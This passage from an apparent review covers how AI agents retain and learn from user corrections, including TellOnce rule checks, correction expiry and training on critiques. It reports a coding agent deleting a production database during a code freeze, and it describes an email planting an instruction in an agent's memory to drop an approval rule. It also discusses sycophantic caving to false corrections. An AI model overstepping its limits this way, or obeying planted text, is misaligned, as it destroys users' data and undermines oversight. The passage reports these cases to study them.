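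Since a random guess is right half the time, Wang and colleagues also calculate how much of the possible benefit survives compaction:

ER = (c_summary − c_none) / (c_restated − c_none)

In the tool-use setting, 60.7 per cent of responses obeyed the constraint when given the summary, compared with 46.1 per cent when the constraint was absent and 98.4 per cent when it was restated. The summary therefore produced (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28 per cent, of the improvement that came from restating the constraint.

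When the model could write any response or tool call, the full conversation worked better. On six of the constraints, the model obeyed in 73 per cent of cases with the full conversation, 32 per cent with a summary and 99.7 per cent with the constraint restated. (These figures leave out responses that the judge couldn't classify.)

An agent that scores well on single requests can still fail often over a long task. If it obeys a rule 98 per cent of the time and each decision is independent, it has about a 13 per cent chance of breaking the rule at least once in seven decisions.

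In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a company that hosts such apps. He reported that the agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. This well-known case looks like a failure to comply, but the agent's admission that it broke the freeze is weak evidence of the cause, like the PocketOS agent's confession. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones. This separation protects production data whether an agent has forgotten a freeze or ignores it.

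### Rules with checks attached

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "access–compliance gap" for the difference between having a correction available and obeying it. To measure this gap, they collected 142 cases from one person's work with coding agents in which the agent did something the person had corrected. They turned 19 of these into new tasks and removed the correction from the instructions. Six models then attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

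| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories found by Mem0, a searchable memory | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. Choosing only the relevant rules didn't help, but checking the agent's work added 16 percentage points. The data covered only 29 preferences from one user, so the exact figures may not hold for other people.

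TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built in response, learns such rules from conversation without changing the model's weights:

1. A language model looks for a correction in each user message. If it finds one, it works out what behaviour the user wants, where the rule applies and what exceptions it has.
2. The system compares the result with its existing rules. It can add a rule, revise an old one or replace it, but it must support each change with the user's own words.
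3. It prepares a check. A short program can count words, for example, but a rule about preserving explanations in code needs a language model to judge the result.
4. It tries the check on three to nine examples. A separate call to the model labels these examples without seeing the expected answers, and the system uses the check only if all the results agree.
5. In later tasks, it gives the agent the relevant rules and runs their checks before an action, after the agent changes a file, and before the agent replies.

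A check can block an action only if it runs beforehand, since afterwards it can only prompt a repair. A rule against deleting a file therefore needs a check before the deletion. If the check doesn't have enough evidence to decide, TellOnce sends the agent a reminder and lets the action go ahead. Letting the action proceed is reasonable for style rules, but it would be safer to stop and ask before a deletion.

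The system learns in the background, so new rules take effect only from a later user message. Until then, the agent can rely only on the conversation.

### How well TellOnce worked

The main tests used travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena and tasks from ClawArena, in which agents answer questions and edit files while the available information changes. Simulated users corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the rules and gave the agents new tasks without corrections. The table shows how often the agents broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem, another memory system, was the best of the competing systems.

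| Test and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
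| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

In the travel tasks, nearly all the improvement came from writing the corrections down as clear rules, and the checks added little. On ClawArena, the checks and the repairs they prompted removed another 15 or 16 points. Task scores hardly changed.

The simulated users were based on three preference profiles. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulation method with real corrections from five AI researchers. The method produced a correction at 95 per cent of the moments when the researcher had made one, and none at 94 per cent of the other moments. But it identified the preference behind the correction only 67 per cent of the time, so real corrections may be harder to learn from.

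The same model, GPT-6 Luna, also wrote the simulated corrections, ran many of TellOnce's checks and judged the final results, without being told which system had produced each one. TellOnce could therefore repair its work using feedback from the model that would later score it, which probably gave it some advantage over the other systems. Using human judges would be a better test.

### When a correction should expire

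A correction can be harmful if it lasts too long. "Don't act until I tell you to" ends when the user gives approval, so an agent that stores it as "never delete emails" would wrongly refuse to do the job afterwards. Approval also lifts the ban only for the actions it covers, so if Yue had said "delete the newsletters", the ban should still have applied to everything else.

TellOnce tries to separate lasting rules from temporary ones by their wording. It stores "in this project, do not add new dependencies" but not "for this refactor only, add no dependencies". "Be detailed this time" leaves a stored rule about short answers unchanged, while "from now on, be more detailed" revises it. In a test with 192 instructions, the system rejected all 48 temporary ones and stored 113 of the 120 lasting ones. It deferred the other 24, which didn't make clear when the rule should apply. The researchers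 had written the instructions to fit these categories, and users are often less explicit.

However, an instruction for a single long task falls between the two. TellOnce leaves it in the conversation, where compaction can remove it. Yue's instruction was probably of this kind. A harness could store these instructions separately for the length of the task, along with the event that ends each one, such as the user approving a list.

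Wang and colleagues' list has the opposite weakness. The small model adds new constraints and skips duplicates, but it has no step for removing a constraint the user has withdrawn. One of their 15 test constraints is not to ask for confirmation before making changes, and another is to show each change and wait. If a user gave both in one session, the list would contain both.

Letting a later instruction override an earlier one is simple, but the two may differ in scope. A user who says "stop asking me" after approving a tenth harmless file name probably doesn't mean that the agent may delete a database without asking. It seems sensible to apply a new restriction immediately, but to ask the user before relaxing an old one that prevents permanent damage.

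Some stored information goes out of date without anyone withdrawing it, such as DROC's record that a shelf was full. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of what agents store between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe summaries that override newer evidence because a search ranks them higher, and saved credentials that still work after the user meant them to expire. Of the 435 works they classified, more dealt with storing and finding information than with correcting or removing it. Recording a date and source with each rule would at least let the agent notice that a rule is old and ask whether it still applies.

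### Who may change a rule

According to Tom's Hardware, after the deletions Yue's agent wrote a new rule into `MEMORY.md`, a file that survives compaction. The rule required the agent to show a plan and get approval before acting. It also banned bulk operations on messages, calendars and "anything external" without approval, although Yue had asked only about email. She may have welcomed the wider rule, but a user could be puzzled when an agent starts asking about tasks it used to do alone. Showing the user the exact wording before saving it would avoid this.

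An agent that can write its own rules can usually rewrite them too. This is risky if the agent also reads text from strangers, because an email could contain an instruction to drop the approval rule. Ding and colleagues point out that such an instruction can enter an agent's memory in one session and take effect much later. TellOnce's requirement to quote the user helps if the harness keeps the user's messages separate from other text the agent reads. Rules that prevent serious damage would be safer stored where the agent can read but not edit them.

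When several people share an agent, the harness also needs to record who made each rule. Suppose one developer says "don't touch the billing code" and a colleague later asks the agent to tidy the whole project. The colleague may not know about the restriction, so the agent should leave the billing code alone and tell the colleague who set the restriction.

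## Training models on corrections

A correction stored as text works only while it is in the model's context. Training can instead build the correction into the model's weights, where it may affect every later task. Most training of this kind uses scores or rankings, but a natural-language correction can also identify the error and how to fix it.

### How much information a sentence holds

Suppose an agent has to file a receipt, an invoice, a contract and a photo, and each could go in any of eight folders. There are 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 arrangements, and the user wants exactly one of them. Identifying it takes 12 bits of information, because each bit halves the number of possibilities.

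On its first attempt, the agent puts the receipt and the invoice in the right folders and the contract in the wrong one. The user checks the documents in that order and stops at the first mistake. The last column applies if the user gives the same kind of feedback every time.

| Feedback | Arrangements left | Information gained | Attempts needed at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 4,095 | 0.0004 bits | 4,096 |
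| "The contract is in the wrong folder" | 56 | 6.2 bits | 29 |
| "The contract belongs in Legal" | 8 | 9 bits | 5 |
| The right folder for all four | 1 | 12 bits | 2 |

A ranking of two attempts gives at most one bit, so the agent might need 12 rankings even if it chose the pairs perfectly.

Much of the information in the second and third rows comes from the user's habit of checking in order, which implies that the receipt and the invoice are right. If the user instead mentions whichever mistake they notice, "The contract is in the wrong folder" gives only 0.2 bits, and "The contract belongs in Legal" gives 3. A learner that wrongly assumed the user had checked everything else would stop looking for other mistakes.

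### When learning from sentences is possible

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out the general case of a task with L steps and S options at each step. The difficulty grows like S^L if the learner is told only whether all the steps are right. It grows like S × L if the feedback identifies the first wrong step, and like L if it also gives the correction. The difficulty stays constant if the feedback gives a full solution.

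Their measure of difficulty is the transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, it is the length of the longest series of attempts in which the feedback on earlier attempts never settles how good the next one will be. The theory makes three assumptions:

- The learner has a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and can tell how good any attempt would be under each.
- It can check whether a hypothesis fits the feedback. A loss ℓ(a, o, η) is 0 if hypothesis η is consistent with feedback o on attempt a, and above 0 if it isn't.
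- The feedback is unbiased, which means that the true hypothesis η* fits it at least as well as any other on average: E[ℓ(a, o, η*)] ≤ E[ℓ(a, o, η)].

The first assumption fails when the speaker means their own left and the robot's list of possible goals doesn't include it. The third allows for occasional mistakes but not for a user who is consistently wrong. Xu and colleagues prove that if the assumptions hold and the feedback distinguishes between the hypotheses at least as well as a score would, learning from it is no harder than learning from scores.

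The HELiX algorithm discards hypotheses that don't fit the feedback. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward under any of them. The total shortfall from the best possible reward over T attempts grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero. It may shrink slowly, since halving the bound on the average takes 16 times as many attempts.

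In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, a version of HELiX built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more reward than the same model reasoning once before each move. This version changes no weights. It relies on the model to produce a varied and plausible set of hypotheses, and Xu and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the model can do so. The theory also has gaps. For example, the transfer eluder dimension can be infinite for an easy problem, such as one where the feedback gives the best action and nothing else about the rewards.

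### Imitating revised answers

One way to train on comments is to have a model revise its answer and then imitate the revision. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did this with summaries of Reddit posts, using versions of GPT-3:

1. A model summarises a post.
2. A paid annotator describes the summary's most important fault.
3. The model writes five revisions based on that comment.
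4. The model judges which revision follows the comment best.
5. GPT-3 trains to write the chosen revision from the post alone.

The loss is −log π(x₁ | c), where c is the post and x₁ is the chosen revision. The loss doesn't include the comment, so the trained model can write a better summary without being given a comment.

The training data had 5,000 posts. The table shows how often people preferred each model's summaries to ones written by a person.

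| Model | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, without this training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on the revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, with a ranking-trained model picking the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

The last figure comes from a separate round of judging. The revisions' lead over human-written summaries could be chance at this size, although the revisions also led with 100 and 1,000 examples. The lead is a little surprising, because the human summaries were better. Scheurer and colleagues found that the revisions were easier for the model to learn to reproduce.

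Much of the improvement came from asking the model for a second draft, even without a comment. People preferred the revision to the original summary 59.4 per cent of the time when the model revised without a comment, 63.9 per cent with one, and 69.1 per cent when the model also picked the best of five revisions. The comments did help the model find the right fault. The chosen revisions fixed the main problem the annotator raised 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.8 per cent for revisions written without the comment.

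Only the largest models used to be able to follow comments. In a test of removing particular words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters got 38.5 per cent exactly right, and a version with 6.7 billion got 8.2 per cent. Much smaller models can now do this kind of work, which has made other methods practical.

### Teaching a model with its own hindsight

A model can often write the response it should have given once the user's complaint is in its context. Self-distillation therefore uses the model with the complaint in context as a teacher for the same model without it.

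Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply it to ordinary chats, where the user's next message serves as the correction. For each token of the original answer, they calculate

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

- x is the conversation up to the answer.
- y_i is the i-th token of the answer, and y_<i is everything before it.
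- o is the user's next message.

A_i is positive if the token is more likely given the user's reply, and training then makes the token more likely without the reply too. If A_i is negative, training makes the token less likely.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user complains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the complaint raises the probability of the word "yes" from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.8 to 0.1. Then A_i is about +0.25 for "yes" and −2.1 for the comma, so training mostly discourages the model from continuing after "yes". A single score for the whole answer would also have penalised the correct "yes".

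The same method can be written as a loss:

L = Σ_i KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y_<i) )

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the bar means the teacher stays fixed during each update. The method needs no reward, rankings or new answers.

The main experiment used about 50,000 replies from about 14,000 real conversations in WildFeedback, a collection that favours chats where users express dissatisfaction or ask for changes. The answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rather than the models in training, so the updates are only an approximation. The table shows scores before and after training.

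| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| Hard maths and coding prompts (ArenaHard) | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

These gains are mostly small, but the feedback came from people who were just trying to get something done. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers worked much worse. It lowered the model's scores on every test and cut its general chat score to 18.9. Trained on unfiltered chats, Qwen3-8B still gained a little on the first two tests but lost 0.6 points on hard prompts. When a user's next message was unrelated, such as a sum after a request for an email, A_i stayed close to zero.

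The method can also fit a model to one person's preferences. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original's more than 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed that user's preference after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new preference. Another model simulated the user and judged the results, so real users may be harder to satisfy.

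### Adding a reward to the critique

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, combine critiques with a score. A model answers a question, receives a critique and answers again. Training then changes how likely the model is to give the second answer straight away, following the gradient

A(y₁) · ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

where x₀ is the original question, y₁ is the second answer, and A is the second answer's score minus the average score of the first answers.

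The choice of average matters. Suppose 20 per cent of first answers are right and, thanks to the critiques, all second answers are. Subtracting the average of the second answers would give A = 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing. Subtracting the average of the first answers gives A = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

In a second method, the model also learns to predict the critique, which gives it something to learn from when every answer fails. The table compares both methods with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and favours those with above-average scores. All figures are for first answers, produced without a critique.

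| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, answer and revision | Learning from second answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Maths (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories (LitBench, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

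The gains are large on puzzles and small in maths, where the figures are for models trained on the DAPO problem set. Replacing the critiques with a sentence that only said whether the answer was right gave worse results.

All the critiques came from Qwen3-235B, and the learner was Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the gain may therefore come from the larger model's ability transferring to the smaller one. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by using one model as both teacher and learner, but their method does not check whether the user was right.

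### Practising how to take a correction

Including a revision in GRPO made Song and colleagues' model better at using critiques, but on most tests its first answers were about as good as those of a model trained with GRPO without the revision. Using critiques well is a worthwhile goal in itself for an agent that people correct as it works. In two February 2026 papers, overlapping teams at Google DeepMind train models directly for this skill.

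Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, call their method RL2F:

1. A student model tries to solve a problem.
2. A program checks the answer. If it is right, the student gets a reward of 1 and the dialogue ends.
3. If it is wrong, a teacher model that has the solution gives a hint without revealing the answer.
4. The student tries again, up to a fixed number of turns. If it never succeeds, the reward is 0.

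The teacher can be a copy of the student, because access to the solution is enough to give it something to teach. Checks suggested that teachers revealed the answer in only 0.3 per cent of cases.

After training on maths dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at solving hard maths problems with a teacher's help. The next table shows how well Flash used a teacher's hints in other subjects. The middle column shows results for a model trained with rewards for single answers.

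| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single-answer training | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Programming (Codeforces) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Language puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The average gain was about 7 points, but at least half of it came from the language puzzles. On ten further tasks without a teacher, such as Wordle and maze navigation, RL2F raised the average from 46.9 to 51.7 per cent. The score on code editing, the task closest to a coding agent's work, fell from 21.3 to 18.7 per cent.

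In one published dialogue, the untrained model receives a precise correction and repeats its wrong answer word for word, much like the models in *Feedback Friction*. The trained model changes its approach after each hint and solves the problem on the third attempt. In another experiment, the student also learned to predict the teacher's hints. It could then criticise its own answers without seeing the solution, and it did better alone than with the teacher.

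*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same set-up with a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, and 2,000 maths problems. Reinforcement learning worked much better than imitating the student's own successful dialogues. After training on dialogues of up to four turns, the model kept improving over ten turns. Single-answer training with four times as many samples did as well on the first turn but fell behind on later turns.

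This training also helped when a simulated user revealed a maths problem bit by bit. It raised the success rate from 62.7 to 69.9 per cent, while single-answer training raised it to 63.7 per cent. The trained model solved 94.1 per cent of problems when given the full problem from the start, so most of the gap between the two settings remains.

Cook and colleagues wanted the model to ask questions as well, so before reinforcement learning they trained it on dialogues in which a useful question replaced some of its wrong answers. The student model wrote these questions after seeing its failed attempt and the solution. The finished model was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification when a problem was incomplete. This might help coding agents, which tend to guess when instructions are vague.

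In both papers, models generated all the feedback, and a program could check the answer to every task. The goal never changed during a dialogue, although people often correct an agent because they have changed their minds.

### Learning to explain mistakes

An agent's mistakes are spread over many actions, so a critique has to say which action was wrong. In October 2026, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, tested whether the explanation adds anything to the corrected action. Their method, CAFT, has three steps:

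1. The agent attempts each training task 16 times.
2. An expert model reviews every action. For each wrong one, it writes a critique and the action the agent should have taken.
3. The agent trains on its own history, including the wrong action and a message saying that the action was wrong. It learns to write the critique and then the corrected action.

The loss is the usual language-model loss, −log π of each target token. Actions that were already right stay in the training data with a tenth of the weight. After training, the agent works normally, without being asked to explain its mistakes.

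The expert was Gemma 4 31B, which was also given reference actions and grading criteria hidden from the agent. The tests covered customer service for an airline and a shop (τ²-Bench) and buying products on a simulated website (WebShop). The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Test and agent | Untrained | Corrected action | Critique only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 35.9% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
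| Customer service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 49.7% | 53.2% | 52.1% |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1% | 66.7% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Customer service, Nemotron 3 Nano | 47.8% | 52.1% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 54.6% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1% | 59.6% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| Shopping, Nemotron 3 Nano | 24.3% | 31.6% | 54.8% | 58.9% |

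Critiques alone beat corrected actions alone in every row, though by only 0.3 points in one. Using both beat corrected actions alone by 8.4 points on average, or 5.6 without Nemotron's unusually large gain in shopping. A critique such as "you changed the booking before checking the customer's identity" presumably applies to more cases than one replacement action does.

Imitating the expert's complete runs cut the agents' success rate in shopping to between 15 and 19 per cent, because they kept searching and never bought anything. Imitation worked better in customer service, where it slightly outperformed CAFT for two of three agents.

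The expert's knowledge also mattered. When the expert lacked the hidden task information, average success with CAFT fell by 7.5 points, and two of the three agents tested did worse than they had with corrected actions from the fully informed expert. Users already have much of this information because they know what they wanted. Zeng and colleagues suggest training on users' corrections as they arrive, but haven't tested it.

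### Relabelling a robot's movements

A robot's policy outputs movements, so it can't train on a correction as text unless it also produces language. OLAF, the system in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, uses a language model to turn the user's sentence into new training labels. Given the actions that led to the correction, the model uses the sentence and general knowledge of how objects behave to select better ones. The policy then trains on the relabelled actions.

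In an invented example, a gripper moves forward and knocks over a cup, and the user says "you should have gone higher before moving across". The recorded label just before the collision is "forward". OLAF might change it to "up" and keep the same camera image, so the policy learns to rise in that situation. The fine-tuning in *Yell At Your Robot*, by contrast, changes which command the robot gives itself, but not how it carries out each command.

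OLAF did consistently better than self-imitation, in which a robot learns from its own runs. Detailed corrections worked better than short ones. Results were worse when the language model chose the new actions without the user's correction, so the improvement didn't come only from the model's general knowledge. Verbal corrections also added to what the robot learned from people taking over the controls.

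Relabelling requires the language model to work out which earlier movement caused the problem, a difficulty that text-only methods mostly avoid. If the cup fell because the robot had gripped a tray badly ten seconds before, changing the last movement trains the robot on the wrong correction.

### Corrections that spread too far

Training on "don't delete that file" could produce an agent that refuses to delete anything. *RLVF* (2024) presents a method for preventing this, called C3PO. GPT-4 takes a piece of verbal feedback and generates prompts where it applies and similar prompts where it doesn't. The method adds unrelated prompts from an existing dataset. In outline, the loss is

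L = L_DPO(in scope) + L_SFT(near scope) + L_SFT(out of scope)

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains the model to reproduce a given answer. Here, its purpose is to keep the model behaving like the original. The table shows how this might work for the file.

| Request | Scope | What training should do |
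|---|---|---|
| Tidy the folder that holds the file | In scope | Prefer the run that keeps the file |
| Delete the temporary files beside it | Near scope | Keep the original behaviour |
| Summarise a report | Out of scope | Keep the original behaviour |

The near-scope examples probably matter most, because they show where the correction stops applying. Reports and temporary files are easy to tell apart, but a user's file and the temporary files next to it may not be. The method also depends on GPT-4 to identify that boundary. If GPT-4 treats the correction as covering every file in the folder, the model will be trained on that mistake.

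The self-distillation loss has no such examples. Kleine Buening and colleagues' models mostly kept their scores on general tests, which is reassuring about their overall ability. But those tests wouldn't detect whether one complaint about a long answer had also shortened answers for people who wanted detail. This matters less in a personalised model, since the person who complained is also the one who gets the later answers.

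A rule in the harness is probably a better way to protect a single file than training, because it can protect the file exactly and is easy to remove. Training makes more sense for a fault that many users correct, such as deleting files without checking what else depends on them.

### Users who are wrong, and models that give in

Suppose a model gives the right date for an event and the user replies with a wrong one. If the model believes the user, it assigns the right date a lower probability after reading the reply, so A_i is negative and self-distillation trains the model away from the right answer. A user could give false corrections deliberately and repeatedly. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish harmless feedback from hostile feedback, and that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's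 prompt to guide how it interprets feedback.

A reward gives some protection against bad critiques. In Song and colleagues' method, if a bad critique leads to a wrong second answer, the score is 0 and the advantage A is negative or zero, so the model doesn't learn to repeat that answer. This works for a maths problem or a program with good tests, but not for matters of taste or a malicious request that passes the tests.

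A model can also learn to please whoever corrects it, which researchers call sycophancy. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage this but leave the question open. Their set-up gives some reason for concern, because the teacher knows the solution and comments only after a wrong answer. The student never has to keep a right answer when challenged, and could learn to change its answer whenever anyone objects. Cook and colleagues' dialogues have the same feature.

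One remedy would be to have the teacher sometimes object to a right answer, and to reward the student for keeping it. The same dialogues could be used to measure how often a model abandons right answers before and after training. An agent trained to defend facts such as dates should still usually defer to its user on preferences, such as which files to keep.

### When rankings are the better choice

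A practical advantage of rankings is that people can choose the better of two summaries without working out what is wrong with the other. Agreement is also easier to measure for rankings than for comments, because two people can describe the same fault in different words or name different faults that are both real. In Scheurer and colleagues' project, two annotators picked the same summary 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choices.

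Rankings also worked better than comments in that project. When a model trained on rankings picked the best of 64 summaries from a model with no training on comments, people preferred the results to those from any model that had only been fine-tuned. This method requires writing 64 summaries for each one the user sees, whereas a model trained on revisions writes one. It's unclear which kind of feedback was cheaper to collect, because the same annotators ranked summaries, wrote comments and wrote their own summaries, and the cost of about $40,000 covers the whole project, including the final judging.

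Comments are more useful than rankings when every answer is bad. Ranking two failed attempts to repair a program may give no information about the bug, while an error message or a user's complaint can help locate it. Collecting comments can also take no extra work, because people already complain to chatbots and coding agents but rarely see two answers side by side.

But a wrong sentence can do more damage than a wrong ranking. In the filing example, a mistaken "The contract belongs in Legal" rules out the right arrangement, and a learner that treats the sentence as certain can never return to that arrangement. A mistaken ranking adds at most one bit of bad information, which later rankings can outweigh. The more specific a correction is, the more reason there is to check it before training on it.
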